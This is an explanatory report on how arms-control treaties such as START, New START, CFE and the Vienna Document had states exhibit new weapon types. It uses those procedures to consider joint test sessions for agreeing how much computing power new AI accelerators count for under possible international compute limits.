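# Exhibitions of new weapon types as a model for joint testing of new AI chips

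## Why treaties required new weapons to be shown, and why AI chips raise the same question

In arms control, an exhibition is a scheduled event at which one state shows another a type of weapon so that inspectors can confirm its declared figures and learn to recognise it later. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote exhibitions into their nuclear treaties, and European states adopted a looser practice for tanks, aircraft and other conventional arms. The same question arises for AI chips because researchers have proposed that governments limit or monitor the computing power used for AI. Rival companies in rival countries make many different models of chip, and two governments cannot hold each other to a common limit until they agree how much computing power each model counts as.

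### Four agreements and what is left of them

The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) between the United States and the Soviet Union capped each side at 1,600 long-range missiles and heavy bombers and 6,000 warheads. It expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START (2010), lowered the caps to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads, according to *The New START Treaty* (2022), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress.

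Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, noted that this left the two countries without a bilateral cap for the first time in decades. They also mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, the Russian daily Kommersant, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits and that Washington had declined because it wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp (2026) in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*. Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according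 to Blinova (2026) in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in 1990, limited battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Its members destroyed about 50,000 weapons according to *Key documents*, from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or about 60,000 according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty)* (2025). Russia stopped implementing the treaty in 2007 and left it on 7 November 2023. NATO's members then suspended it. France said it chose suspension so that the treaty might one day resume, in a note included in *Treaty on Conventional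 Armed Forces in Europe*, from the Dutch government's Treaty Database. Belarus suspended the treaty towards all parties in 2024. The treaty still exists in law, but neither Russia nor NATO applies it.

The Vienna Document, adopted in 1990 and last updated in 2011, sets no caps. It commits the 57 OSCE states, politically but not legally, to exchange data on their forces every year, announce large exercises and accept inspections. A state that deploys a new type of major weapon must also demonstrate it to the others, and the OSCE's *Decision No. 11/10* (2010) sets a deadline of one year. Of the four agreements, only the Vienna Document is still in operation, and Russia abandoned it permanently in March 2022, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025). In *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange*, Rosa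 Hernández (2023) quotes Sergei Shoigu, then Russia's defence minister, complaining that without trust "the verification mechanism actually becomes a source of intelligence information". A government that had to give its newest AI chip to foreign engineers could raise the same objection.

### Why the type mattered

Warheads are hard to count. They sit under the nose of a missile, which is itself in a silo, a submarine or a canister, and the satellites that did most of the monitoring could photograph only the outside. START's negotiators therefore chose to count launchers instead. Each party counted the other's launchers, assumed that every launcher held a missile, and multiplied by the number of warheads that the two sides had attributed to that type of missile, whatever a particular missile carried. The treaty text in the US State Department's *START Treaty* refers to a memorandum that lists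 these numbers for the types already in service. The number was usually the most warheads that the type had ever carried in flight tests. The parties established it partly from telemetry, the technical data a missile sends back in flight, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

The Soviet SS-25 missile carried one warhead and the SS-24 carried ten, so fifty launchers could hold 50 warheads or 500, depending on the missile type.

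START's counting rules could give totals far from the number of warheads actually deployed. The US Navy converted four Trident submarines to carry conventional weapons but left their missile compartments in place, so each still counted as 24 missiles with eight warheads apiece. Together the four counted as 768 warheads, though they carried none. In START's last data exchange, in July 2009, the United States had over 5,900 deployed warheads by the treaty's rules, while the Pentagon put the number below 2,200. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) drew attention to this gap. For bombers, the rules could give too low a count. An American bomber that could carry up to 20 long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, and a Soviet one that could carry 16 counted as eight. The parties could accept such errors because the attributed numbers were partly conventions, known to both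 sides, fixed in advance and open to negotiation.

A new type did not fit this system because it had no attributed number. Its launchers could not be counted in the total, and an inspector or photo analyst who had never seen it might mistake it for a type with a lower number. The SALT II treaty of 1979 had already required each side to build visible differences into weapons that fell under different limits, such as bombers that could and could not carry nuclear cruise missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011). START went further by requiring canisters for different types of missile to be distinguishable and by letting inspectors examine a new type at an exhibition.

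New START dropped attributed warhead numbers for missiles but kept exhibitions. Each party declared how many warheads its deployed missiles actually carried, and the other could check a missile it picked at random, in up to ten such inspections a year. The United States agreed to show Russia, once, that its B-1 bombers could no longer carry nuclear weapons, and to give the converted aircraft a distinguishing feature that both sides would record. It also agreed to exhibit its four converted submarines. Inspectors still had to know what kind of object they were looking at, even when they could check a missile's contents directly. For a weapon that fitted no existing category, the parties could turn to their joint commission, the standing body where they settled technical questions.

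The Moscow Treaty of 2002 capped deployed strategic warheads at 1,700 to 2,200 on each side but did not define a deployed warhead, so the two states counted differently. The United States included bomber weapons stored near its bombers, Russia left out all bomber weapons, and neither could confirm the other's total.

### Why a chip has no single speed

An accelerator is a chip for AI arithmetic, mainly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, and Huawei's Ascend processors are their main Chinese rivals. Developers link thousands of accelerators to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers using huge amounts of data, and then use many more to run it for customers.

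Engineers state an accelerator's speed in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations it completes in a second. That speed means little without the precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers are coarser but faster to process, and much AI work tolerates them well. Nvidia's specifications for its 2022 H100 give about 67 trillion operations a second for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The chip's circuits for multiplying tables of numbers reach about 990 trillion at 16 bits and 1,980 trillion at 8 bits, nearly thirty times the 32-bit figure. Chips can also use different 8-bit formats. Huawei announced in 2025 that its Ascend 950 would support one of its own design as well as the common ones. The US export-control measure, total processing performance (TPP), is meant to adjust for such differences by multiplying a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions,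 by the bit length of the operation.

These figures all give peak performance, the speed the hardware could reach if every arithmetic unit worked all the time. Sustained performance, the speed a chip keeps up on a real task, is lower, sometimes much lower, often because numbers arrive from memory more slowly than the arithmetic units can use them. It also depends on the stack of compilers, libraries and drivers that programs use to run on the chip (CUDA for Nvidia, CANN for Huawei). A better stack can make the same chip noticeably faster a year after its owner bought it, whereas software updates never added warheads to a missile.

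Suppose two states agree to equal limits on computing power. One holds 100,000 accelerators of its own make, and the other holds 150,000 of a different make. If one of the second state's chips counts as two thirds of one of the first's, the two states are level. If it counts as half, the second state has the equivalent of only 75,000 of the first state's chips and may add 50,000 more of its own. Each government therefore has a reason to skew the ratio in its own favor.

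START used the highest figure from testing. The rough equivalent for chips is peak performance, and using it would cause a similar distortion. A chip with fast arithmetic and slow memory would count for more than it delivers, as a half-loaded missile did. A government whose chips fall well short of their peak would presumably press for a sustained figure, while its rival would press for the peak. The sustained figure is closer to what matters, but it depends on the task, the software and the honesty of whoever did the tuning.

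AI chips are also harder to recognise than weapons. Analysts can find a large data centre in satellite pictures, but they cannot tell which accelerators are in its racks. An inspector inside would see rows of similar metal boxes.

### Proposals and talks on AI computing

As of December 2026, no treaty limits AI computing. The strictest draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. The draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and have states move any cluster larger than 16 "H100-equivalents" into facilities open to monitoring. The unit is based on Nvidia's H100 chip, so the draft needs a conversion rate for every other accelerator, including Huawei's. China would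 have to accept both the rate and the use of an American chip as the standard.

Other work focuses on how to verify compliance. Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in a 2025 working paper for the American research organisation RAND, describe six ways in which rival states might verify each other's conduct. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices that inspectors would attach to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Much of the hardware does not exist yet. Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin School, also in 2025, examined several possible agreements and concluded that governments could build a sound verification system in years rather than decades if the leading powers made a serious effort. A device that records how long a chip has run is not enough to enforce a limit on total computing, because converting hours into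 operations also requires a performance figure for that model of chip.

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI several times in 2026, but none of the reported steps addresses how much computing power either country may hold. A summit in Beijing in May produced an agreement to start new talks on AI safety, and former US officials told Chow (2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*) that such talks would give Washington a useful view of China's advances and weaknesses. By September the two sides had signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, then proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, but chip export controls were not part of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Days later the governments agreed to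 a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a round in November and a communication channel, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). In November, by the US government's account, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always have a part in military decisions made by AI, though neither side explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

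The equivalent of a weapons exhibition for AI chips would be a joint test session, where engineers from both sides would run agreed tests on a new accelerator and settle the figure used to count it. The name and design are illustrative. They extend the practice of the weapons treaties and are not based on a published proposal.

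## How a START exhibition worked, step by step

START had the most detailed exhibition rules of the four agreements, down to the number of tape measures an inspection team could bring. The rules are in a protocol that the two presidents signed with the treaty in Moscow on 31 July 1991. The Federation of American Scientists provides the full text (*Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*) and the US government's commentary (*Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*), which often gives the reason for a rule.

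The protocol provided for twelve kinds of on-site inspection. For seven of them, the inspecting party had to give only 16 hours' warning before its team landed, and it could name the place it wanted to see some hours after that. Surprise helps inspectors count the missiles at a base, because the other side might otherwise move some away, but it does not help them measure a missile's length. Both sides knew the date and place of an exhibition at least two weeks ahead.

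### Missiles, bombers and converted aircraft

Technical characteristics exhibitions were for missiles. Each party showed one missile of every type and variant and, for missiles that travelled by road or rail, one launcher of every version. The inspecting party checked the dimensions and some other declared data.

Distinguishability exhibitions covered bombers and the cruise missiles they carried. A bomber equipped for nuclear weapons but not for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as only one warhead, so inspectors had to learn to tell it from the cruise-missile carriers. Each party showed one aircraft of every type, category and variant. Inspectors examined each aircraft's distinguishing features and how many cruise missiles it was equipped to carry. They could bring neutron detectors to check that objects the exhibiting party called non-nuclear were not nuclear. The American B-2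 was exempt because nobody had flight-tested a long-range nuclear cruise missile from it.

Baseline exhibitions covered every aircraft in certain groups: bombers converted to carry only non-nuclear weapons, training bombers, and former bombers that now did other work. Inspectors can learn what a type looks like from one example, but they cannot tell from it whether each converted aircraft has lost its nuclear equipment. According to the commentary, neither side had any non-nuclear heavy bombers when the treaty was signed and only the Soviet Union had the other two groups, so at first only the Soviet Union had to hold these exhibitions. The United States would have had a similar obligation if it had ever tested a long-range nuclear cruise missile from the B-2. Soviet inspectors could then have picked up to 30 percent of the B-2s at each base, excluding any on alert. The negotiators settled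 on 30 percent partly because the US Air Force normally had at least that share of its bombers at home.

The parties exhibited their existing missiles and bombers before START entered into force in December 1994. A separate agreement required them to do so within 240 days of signature. They did not have to exhibit anything that inspectors had already seen. The Soviet Union could also exhibit the old SS-11, SS-17 and SS-19 missiles it was due to scrap by having inspectors measure one of each when the scrapping began.

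### Notice and arrival

Suppose that Russia, which took over most of the Soviet Union's role under START, built a new missile. The treaty counted it as a new type if it differed from every earlier type in at least one of several ways. It could have a different number of stages or kind of propellant, differ by 10 percent or more in length or launch weight (the weight of the whole loaded missile), or differ by 5 percent or more in the diameter of its first stage. A difference of 21 percent or more in throw-weight (the weight of the payload) also counted if the length of the first stage had changed by at least 5 percent. A smaller change could make the missile a new variant of an old type, which Russia would also have to exhibit.

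The United States would have heard of the missile well before seeing it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Notifications* lists notices of the first prototype's planned departure from its factory, the way the missile would be based, its throw-weight, and the decision to treat the prototype as a new type. The parties sent these notices through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, directly linked offices in Washington and Moscow. For a new variant, or a new version of a mobile launcher, the notice was due within five days of the change, and photographs had to follow through diplomatic channels within 48 hours.

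The notice also named the place and date of the exhibition, which had to fall between 15 and 30 days later. The exhibiting party chose the site, so it could pick a hangar with nothing else of interest in it. This presumably made the visit easier to accept, and the inspecting party lost little because the purpose was to look at one missile.

American inspectors would then have announced their arrival at least 72 hours ahead, giving their names, which had to be on a list Russia had already approved. A team had at most ten members (fifteen in the treaty's first months), and at least two had to speak the host's language. They landed between one and three days before the exhibition, and the exhibiting party took them to the site. The exhibiting party only had to get them there on time, whereas the protocol set a nine-hour limit for most short-notice inspections. According to the commentary, exhibitions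 didn't need a more precise deadline.

At the site, an escort from the exhibiting party had one hour for the safety briefing and the introduction. The escort told the inspectors how many items of each type, variant and version were on show and, where applicable, pointed out their distinguishing features in photographs, slides or drawings. Inspectors could talk to site staff only through the escort. They then had 24 hours to do their work, or longer if they needed it.

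### Parts on display

The Russian side would have had to show four things close together: the assembled missile outside its canister, a separate first stage, the launch canister, and the dispensing mechanism, which releases the warheads one after another. Not every missile had a canister or a separate dispensing mechanism. A canister is a sealed tube that some missiles stay in for their whole service life and are fired from. The exhibiting party could show it empty or with a missile inside, but that missile had to be shown without its front section, which holds the warheads. The party did not have to display any warheads.

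The rules on fuel are in an annex to the protocol, the U.S. State Department's *Procedures for Confirming the Dimensions of ICBMs and SLBMs* (land-based and submarine-launched long-range missiles). For a new solid-fuel type, the exhibiting party could usually choose whether the assembled missile contained propellant, was empty, or was an inert copy. The separate first stage had to contain propellant. If the missile counted as new because of its length, the assembled missile had to contain propellant too. The annex gives no reason, but it is probably that an empty shell can be built to any length, while a stage with its propellant is much more likely to be real.

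In the annex, the negotiators also adapted the general rule to particular weapons. The United States would exhibit its ten-warhead Peacekeeper only in separate stages, not as a complete missile. The Soviet Union would do the same with its SS-13, except that inspectors would measure the second and third stages as a unit. The Soviet Union did not have to show the first stage of its submarine-launched missiles separately, and inspectors measured that stage on the complete missile. If the United States still had doubts, it could ask to have the stage confirmed when the Soviet Union first scrapped a missile of that type, but its request had to state what it wanted to confirm.

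### Measuring with tape and plumb line

The escort showed the inspectors where on each item the exhibiting party had taken its measurements, with a sketch if necessary, and the inspectors measured there. They could check the length and diameter of the first stage and of the whole missile, and the diameter of the second or third stage if it was different. According to the commentary, this in effect limited them to the measurements needed to confirm the declared data. It also removed a source of honest disagreement, because two people who measure a missile from different points on its nozzle will get different lengths.

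Under the protocol, the length of a solid-fuel mobile missile's first stage is measured from where the rear dome of the motor casing meets the nozzle to the highest point of the front dome. The casing holds the propellant and largely determines what the stage can do. A missile builder could change the length of the outer shell more easily than that of the casing.

Inspectors could bring only the tools listed in another annex, the U.S. State Department's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*. An American team at a missile exhibition could bring five 30-metre tapes and ten 3-metre tapes, two scales for putting the same tension on a tape each time, two calipers with micrometer screws, spirit levels, plumb lines, magnifying glasses and three log books. The Soviet list was shorter, with ten tapes, two measuring sticks, four plumb bobs and a suitcase. Each inspector also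 carried a flashlight, a compass, a pocket calculator and a radiation badge. Neutron detectors were on the list for bomber exhibitions but not for missiles, and neither list included a device for seeing inside a missile.

Under the annex's rules for using the tapes, inspectors measured every dimension at least twice and took the average if the two results were within 1 percent of each other. Otherwise they kept measuring until two results agreed that closely. They could find a diameter by measuring across the cylinder, around it, or between two vertical lines that just touched its sides, and they repeated this at several points along its length.

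The average then had to be within 3 percent of the declared figure. For a hypothetical first stage with a declared length of 8 metres, any average from 7.76 to 8.24 metres would have passed. Readings of 8.06 and 8.10 metres, about half a percent apart, would have averaged 8.08 metres, which is 1 percent above the declared length. An inspector and a member of the escort signed each measurement as soon as they had taken it. The signed figures went into a report, which the lead inspector and a member of the escort also signed.

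The 3 percent tolerance was smaller than the minimum difference in length or diameter that could make a missile a new type, which was 5 percent. But errors of 3 percent on two missiles could together hide a 5 percent difference, and START had a safeguard for one such case. If a missile counted as new because its first stage had a different length, the exhibiting party also had to show the first stage of the older type, unless inspectors had already confirmed its length. The comparison then used measured lengths instead of declared ones. If measuring the stage required a special procedure, the parties' joint commission had to agree on one, and according to the commentary, the new missile could not be deployed until it did.

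The 3 percent margin also fitted the rule that inspectors later used on visits to bases. They could look only into containers, vehicles and buildings large enough to hold a missile or a first stage, and the basic test of "large enough" was 97 percent of the item's specified dimensions. Overstating a missile's length would not have put any container that could hold it off limits. The exhibition would have exposed a missile more than 3 percent shorter than declared, so any container that could hold the real missile would have been at least 97 percent of the declared length and thus open to inspection. For many missiles the parties used an even smaller reference size, such as 90 percent of the length of the first stage, which gave inspectors a further margin.

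### Photographs

At the inspectors' request, a member of the escort took three photographs of each item with the exhibiting party's camera. The inspecting party could later use these to recognise the type. The photographs had to meet agreed quality standards, and except for bombers, the camera had to point at right angles to the item's long axis to show its true proportions. The general rules for photography let inspectors first look through the viewfinder to check that the object was in frame and in focus. They could also have the host stand a measuring stick upright against it for scale.

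Inspectors never operated a camera, even their own. If something about an item remained unclear, the escort took two pictures with the inspectors' instant camera, and each side kept one. The escort could thus see exactly what the inspectors were recording, and neither side could later produce a picture that the other had not seen. The inspecting party gave up little, since it still decided what the pictures should show.

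### A mobile missile beside its predecessors

For missiles on trucks and trains, START added a test of what the equipment could do. The counting rule assumed that each launcher held a missile of its own type, but a mobile launcher could in principle carry and fire a different missile if it fitted in the canister. If a hundred truck-mounted launchers for a missile counted as one warhead could also fire a new missile with three, the treaty total would be 100 warheads while the real force could have 300.

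The protocol began with a comparison of sizes. If the new missile was longer or wider than the launch canister of every older mobile type, it could not fit into any of them, and an ordinary exhibition was enough. Otherwise, either party could call for additional procedures if the notice of the new type left it doubting whether inspectors could tell the new canister and launcher from the old ones.

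The exhibiting party then had to display the new missile with its own canister, along with a canister and a launcher for each older mobile type. It had to show the external differences between the canisters and also the "functionally related" ones, which come from how the equipment works, not from changes such as a coat of paint. Finally, it had to demonstrate that the old missiles could not be launched from the new canister, nor the new missile from any of the old ones.

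The last requirement was much harder than measuring a length, because a government had to prove that something was impossible. The protocol does not specify what would count as proof. If a demonstration was unconvincing, the matter could be taken to the joint commission. The online text of the protocol gives the right to do this to the exhibiting party, which makes little sense. The commentary gives it to the inspecting party, which is surely what the negotiators meant.

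The commission also wrote separate agreements for particular missiles, so the general text evidently did not cover every case. A U.S. Department of Defense list of the commission's agreements includes one on exhibiting the first stage of the silo-based SS-24 and another on the silo-launched RS-12M Variant 2, the Russian missile better known as the Topol-M.

### Launch weight and the missing scales

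Inspectors could measure a missile's length with a tape during an exhibition, but when the parties signed START they had not agreed on how to weigh one. The equipment annex lists weighing devices only "as agreed by the Parties" in the joint commission, and also leaves the method of using them to the commission. A large missile weighs as much as a loaded railway wagon, and one that contains solid propellant is also an explosive hazard.

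A party could declare a missile a new type if its launch weight differed by as little as 10 percent from that of older types, a change nobody could see from outside. The inspecting party then had the right to weigh the new missile and the older types used for comparison, or to establish their weights by some other agreed means. The parties had to agree on the procedure in the joint commission before the first missile of the new type could be deployed.

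The rule put pressure on a government that wanted to deploy a new missile, since it could not go ahead without an agreed method. It also let the other government block the missile by failing to agree. The negotiators saw this problem, and on 29 July 1991, two days before the signing, the parties jointly stated that they would negotiate the procedures in good faith and would not delay them artificially. The original text also set a deadline of two years after the treaty entered into force. The commission later changed this to one year after either party proposed a procedure, so that the period would begin only when a party needed one.

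Weight also determined which missiles counted as "heavy." START prohibited new types of heavy missile, defined as those above 106,000 kilograms. A party that believed a new missile exceeded this limit could raise the matter in the commission, though this did not necessarily lead to a weighing.

Weight is the part of START's procedure that most resembles the problem of chips. It mattered for the treaty, but inspectors could not determine it by looking at the missile, so both sides had to accept a method for measuring it. A rule that delayed deployment until the method was settled would be harder on a chip company than it was on a missile force, because START's missiles took years to move from prototype to deployment, while Nvidia now releases a new generation of accelerators about every year and takes orders in advance.

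### What New START kept

New START covered exhibitions in a single section of its protocol, Section VIII of Part Five, and put the technical details in an annex. Each party still had to exhibit every new type and the first item of each type it converted, such as the American B-1 bomber. The Congressional Research Service noted that monitoring as a whole became cheaper and less complex than under START.

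Some of the simplification came from simpler counting rules, which left less to demonstrate at exhibitions. New START counted every deployed nuclear bomber as one warhead, whatever it carried. Inspectors therefore no longer had to tell a bomber with cruise missiles from one with bombs, which had been the most demanding part of START's distinguishability exhibitions. New START also stopped attributing a set number of warheads to each type of missile, which removed one reason for concern about which missile a mobile launcher might fire.

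The notices changed little. In the forms published by the U.S. Department of Defense, a party reporting a prototype gave the location, a unique identifier, and the length and diameter of the assembled missile and of its first stage, in metres to two decimal places. The party used a second form to declare the missile a new type and to give the technical data and the place and date of the exhibition.

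### The exhibitions of 2011 and 2019

Both parties used the procedure in New START's first year. In 2011 Russia exhibited the RS-24 (Yars), a new truck-mounted missile with several warheads, together with its mobile launcher. American officials described the exhibition as their first chance to see the missile close up. The United States exhibited the B-2A, a bomber in service since the 1990s. Russian inspectors were able to formally examine the aircraft, which START had exempted from distinguishability exhibitions.

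The best-known exhibition under New START was of the Avangard, a glider that a long-range missile carries to the edge of space. The glider then flies towards its target at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre on the way, so its path is harder to predict than an ordinary warhead's. Russia's defence ministry announced that it had shown the Avangard system to American inspectors on 24–26 November 2019, in accordance with the treaty and to help keep it viable. Russia declared the first Avangard missiles in service on 27 December.

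The ministry did not say what the inspectors saw or whether the glider itself was uncovered, and its short announcement gave no dimensions. Neither government has published the inspection report. The missile underneath was not new. Russia put the first gliders on the SS-19, a 1970s Soviet design that the annex to START had already listed for measurement in the early 1990s. The glider was new, but inspectors with tape measures could have learned little about how far it flies or how sharply it turns.

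Still, by exhibiting the Avangard under New START's procedures, Russia accepted that missiles carrying the glider counted towards the treaty's limits. It had presented the Avangard in 2018 as a weapon that no missile defence could stop, and it might have argued that the treaty, which was written for ordinary warheads, did not apply.

### Range, payload and accuracy

Inspectors left an exhibition with confirmed dimensions, photographs and a good idea of how to recognise the missile type at a base or in a satellite picture. Exhibitions did not include test flights, and inspectors did not learn the missile's range or accuracy or see how many warheads it could release.

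Under START, the parties got that kind of information from flight tests, whose telemetry gave them a missile's throw-weight and its attributed number of warheads. Each side could also examine the front of a few missiles in service every year to check that they carried no more than the attributed number. Exhibitions could be short and simple because other parts of the treaty dealt with performance.

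An accelerator's speed would matter much more than its size and appearance. A joint test session would have to include both physical measurements, like those START inspectors took with tapes, and performance data, like that the parties obtained from missile flight tests.

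## How new tanks and aircraft were declared and demonstrated in Europe

Under the CFE treaty's *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990), a state that brought a new tank or aircraft into service sent the other parties a few figures and a set of photographs. The treaty had no equivalent of START's exhibitions for new types, so the other parties did not have to travel to see the weapon and did not measure it.

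The parties could manage with so little information because every tank counted as one under the limit, whether it was a Soviet T-34 from the Second World War, an American M-1 or a German Leopard 2. They only had to agree which category a vehicle belonged to, not how many T-34s an M-1 was worth. The treaty defined a tank as a tracked armoured vehicle that weighed at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and had a gun of at least 75 millimetres. The Soviet PT-76, a light amphibious tank, had a big enough gun but weighed too little, so it is on a separate list of "heavy armament combat vehicles".

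The figures that states exchanged matched these thresholds. For a tank, a state gave the main gun's calibre and the unladen weight. For artillery, it gave only the calibre, because the treaty covered pieces of 100 millimetres and above. For a combat aircraft, it gave the type and national name but no technical figures. A treaty that counted every AI chip as one chip would need equally little data, but it would favour whichever state had the fastest chips.

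### Types and exemplars

The protocol lists the types in service when the parties signed the treaty on 19 November 1990. Every model and version of a listed type counted as that type, so the entry "M-60" also covered the M-60A1 and the M-60A3. The US government's commentary, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article XXII*, calls this the "type rule". The lists have two columns, roughly one for each alliance, but the Soviet-designed T-72 is in both because Germany had inherited East Germany's tanks six weeks before the signing.

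For each type, a state chose one model as the "exemplar" and photographed it from the side, the front and above. It did not have to photograph other models with no significant external differences, but it had to write their names on the side view, along with the technical data. This approach would work less well for AI chips, because two versions can look identical but run at very different speeds.

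The photographs had to be black and white, 13 by 18 centimetres and in sharp focus. The vehicle had to fill at least 80 percent of the picture's width or height, and for side and front views the camera had to be level with it. A gauge with alternating black and white sections, each half a metre long, stood beside the vehicle so that an analyst could estimate the vehicle's dimensions.

A CFE state had to notify the others when a new type, model or version entered service with its armed forces between the Atlantic and the Urals, and send the data and photographs at the same time. It could therefore deploy a new tank before it told anyone, and it did not need the others' consent. The United States did not have to declare a tank that it kept in America. START required notices much earlier, beginning with a prototype's planned departure from the factory.

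The parties had to begin updating the lists within 60 days of a notice, through the Joint Consultative Group, the treaty's commission in Vienna. The updates did not count as amendments, so the 22 signatories did not have to ratify every new entry. According to the American commentary, agreeing to the lists did not mean accepting the technical data that other states had supplied. Each state was responsible only for the accuracy of its own figures.

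The 1990 texts contain no further step at which the other parties could see a new type. The Joint Consultative Group could have arranged one later for a particular weapon, but there might be little public record of it, because the *Protocol on the Joint Consultative Group* (1990) made the group's proceedings confidential unless the group decided otherwise.

### Troop carriers and their look-alikes

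Photographs of the outside were not enough to identify armoured personnel carriers, which carry infantry squads, because armies use the same hulls for command posts, radio vehicles, mortar carriers and repair vehicles. The treaty called these variants "look-alikes" and did not count them towards the limit on armoured combat vehicles. The list of look-alikes for the Soviet BTR-60 alone has more than a dozen entries. Some look-alikes still counted in another category, such as the American M106, whose 107-millimetre mortar the treaty counted as artillery.

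The parties had to list each exempt variant by name. The Soviet BTR-40 counted as a troop carrier, but its command-post version, the BTR-40 CP, did not. Any other variant of the BTR-40 counted, even if it could no longer carry troops, so a state gained nothing by converting vehicles in a way the others had not accepted. An agreement on chips could use the same default, so that an accelerator with some features disabled would count in full unless the parties had listed that version separately.

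For each look-alike, a state also had to supply a photograph of the interior that clearly showed what made the vehicle different. Inspectors who later found such a vehicle at a base could compare it with the picture. Under the *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection*, they could have the doors or hatches opened and look in from outside, though the host could cover sensitive equipment. They had the right to determine that the vehicle could not carry an infantry squad, but not to climb in and examine the radios.

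The Soviet MT-LB, a tracked vehicle, needed its own rule. East European armies used it to carry troops, as did the Soviet army in the far north, but the Soviet army used most of its MT-LBs to tow anti-tank guns that the treaty did not limit. Soviet negotiators insisted on leaving the MT-LB out of the treaty. NATO's members eventually accepted a Soviet proposal to alter the towing vehicles so that they could not carry a squad, and in return the Soviet Union agreed to count the rest.

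An unmodified MT-LB counted as a troop carrier. To modify one, mechanics had to remove the squad's seats on the left side and weld ammunition racks to the side and floor at six or more points. The parties had 40 months from the treaty's entry into force to do this, and could do it anywhere, not only at the sites they had designated for reducing their forces.

The Soviet Union reported that it had modified 8,900 of its 10,200 MT-LBs by the time it signed. That number equalled almost a third of the 30,000 armoured combat vehicles that the treaty allowed each alliance. A mechanic with a cutting torch could have undone the welds, and a photograph of one modified vehicle could not show that the others had been modified. The rule therefore depended on inspectors opening hatches at the bases they visited.

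### Disarmed aircraft and helicopters

The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* lists four types of on-site inspection under the CFE treaty: inspections of declared sites, challenge inspections elsewhere, inspections to certify conversions, and inspections to watch states reduce their forces. Inspectors might see a new tank while visiting a base, but none of the four was for introducing a new type of weapon. The protocols on aircraft and helicopters provided for physical checks of particular machines, but only to confirm that a state had disarmed them.

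The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reclassification of Specific Models or Versions* (1990) covered seven two-seat training versions of older Soviet aircraft. A state could take up to 550 of them out of the count, including no more than 130 MiG-25Us, if they had no weapon mounts, aiming equipment, or reconnaissance and electronic warfare systems. At least 42 days before it disarmed the first aircraft of each model, it had to send the other states a diagram of the weapon systems and a list of the parts it would remove. It also had to send photographs of each part's location before and after removal.

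Other parties could then inspect the result. The owner could not refuse these inspections, which did not count against anyone's quota. If no party raised a doubt within 30 days of the notice of completion, the aircraft was no longer counted, even if no one had inspected it. NATO members did not use the procedure because their two-seat trainers were fully capable of combat and too valuable to disarm.

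The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Categorisation of Combat Helicopters* (1990) applied the same method to attack helicopters that a state wanted to reclassify for support work. Mechanics removed the mounts and aiming systems for guided weapons. Each airframe also had to carry a permanently stamped manufacturer's serial number, presumably to prevent anyone from swapping a disarmed helicopter for an armed one.

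### Demonstrations under the Vienna Document

The Vienna Document does require states to show new weapons to each other. States also have to supply more data on a new type than the CFE treaty required. Under the OSCE's *Vienna Document 1992 of the negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1992), they added the following to the type and name and the figures that the CFE treaty already called for:

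| Weapon | CFE treaty | Added for new types in the Vienna Document |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tank | Gun calibre, unladen weight | Night vision, additional armour, track width, ability to float, snorkel |
| Armoured personnel carrier | Type and calibre of any weapons | Night vision, number of seats, ability to float, snorkel |
| Rocket launcher | Calibre | Number of tubes |
| Combat aircraft | No figures | Built-in weapons |
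| Helicopter | No figures | Main role, built-in weapons |

Most of the additions need only a yes or no, but they give more information about what a weapon can do. For example, whether a tank can float does not affect its category, but it matters to a neighbour across a river.

The first state to deploy a new type in Europe must also invite all the others to a demonstration. The host decides how long it lasts and what the visitors see. It sends invitations at least 42 days ahead, listing the equipment that visitors may use, and the invited states reply within 21 days. The visitors' governments pay for their travel. The 1992 text called for a demonstration "at the earliest opportunity", and a later version added a one-year limit. Since 2010 a state may hold the demonstration before deployment. The OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* explains that this lets states combine it with other events and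 save money.

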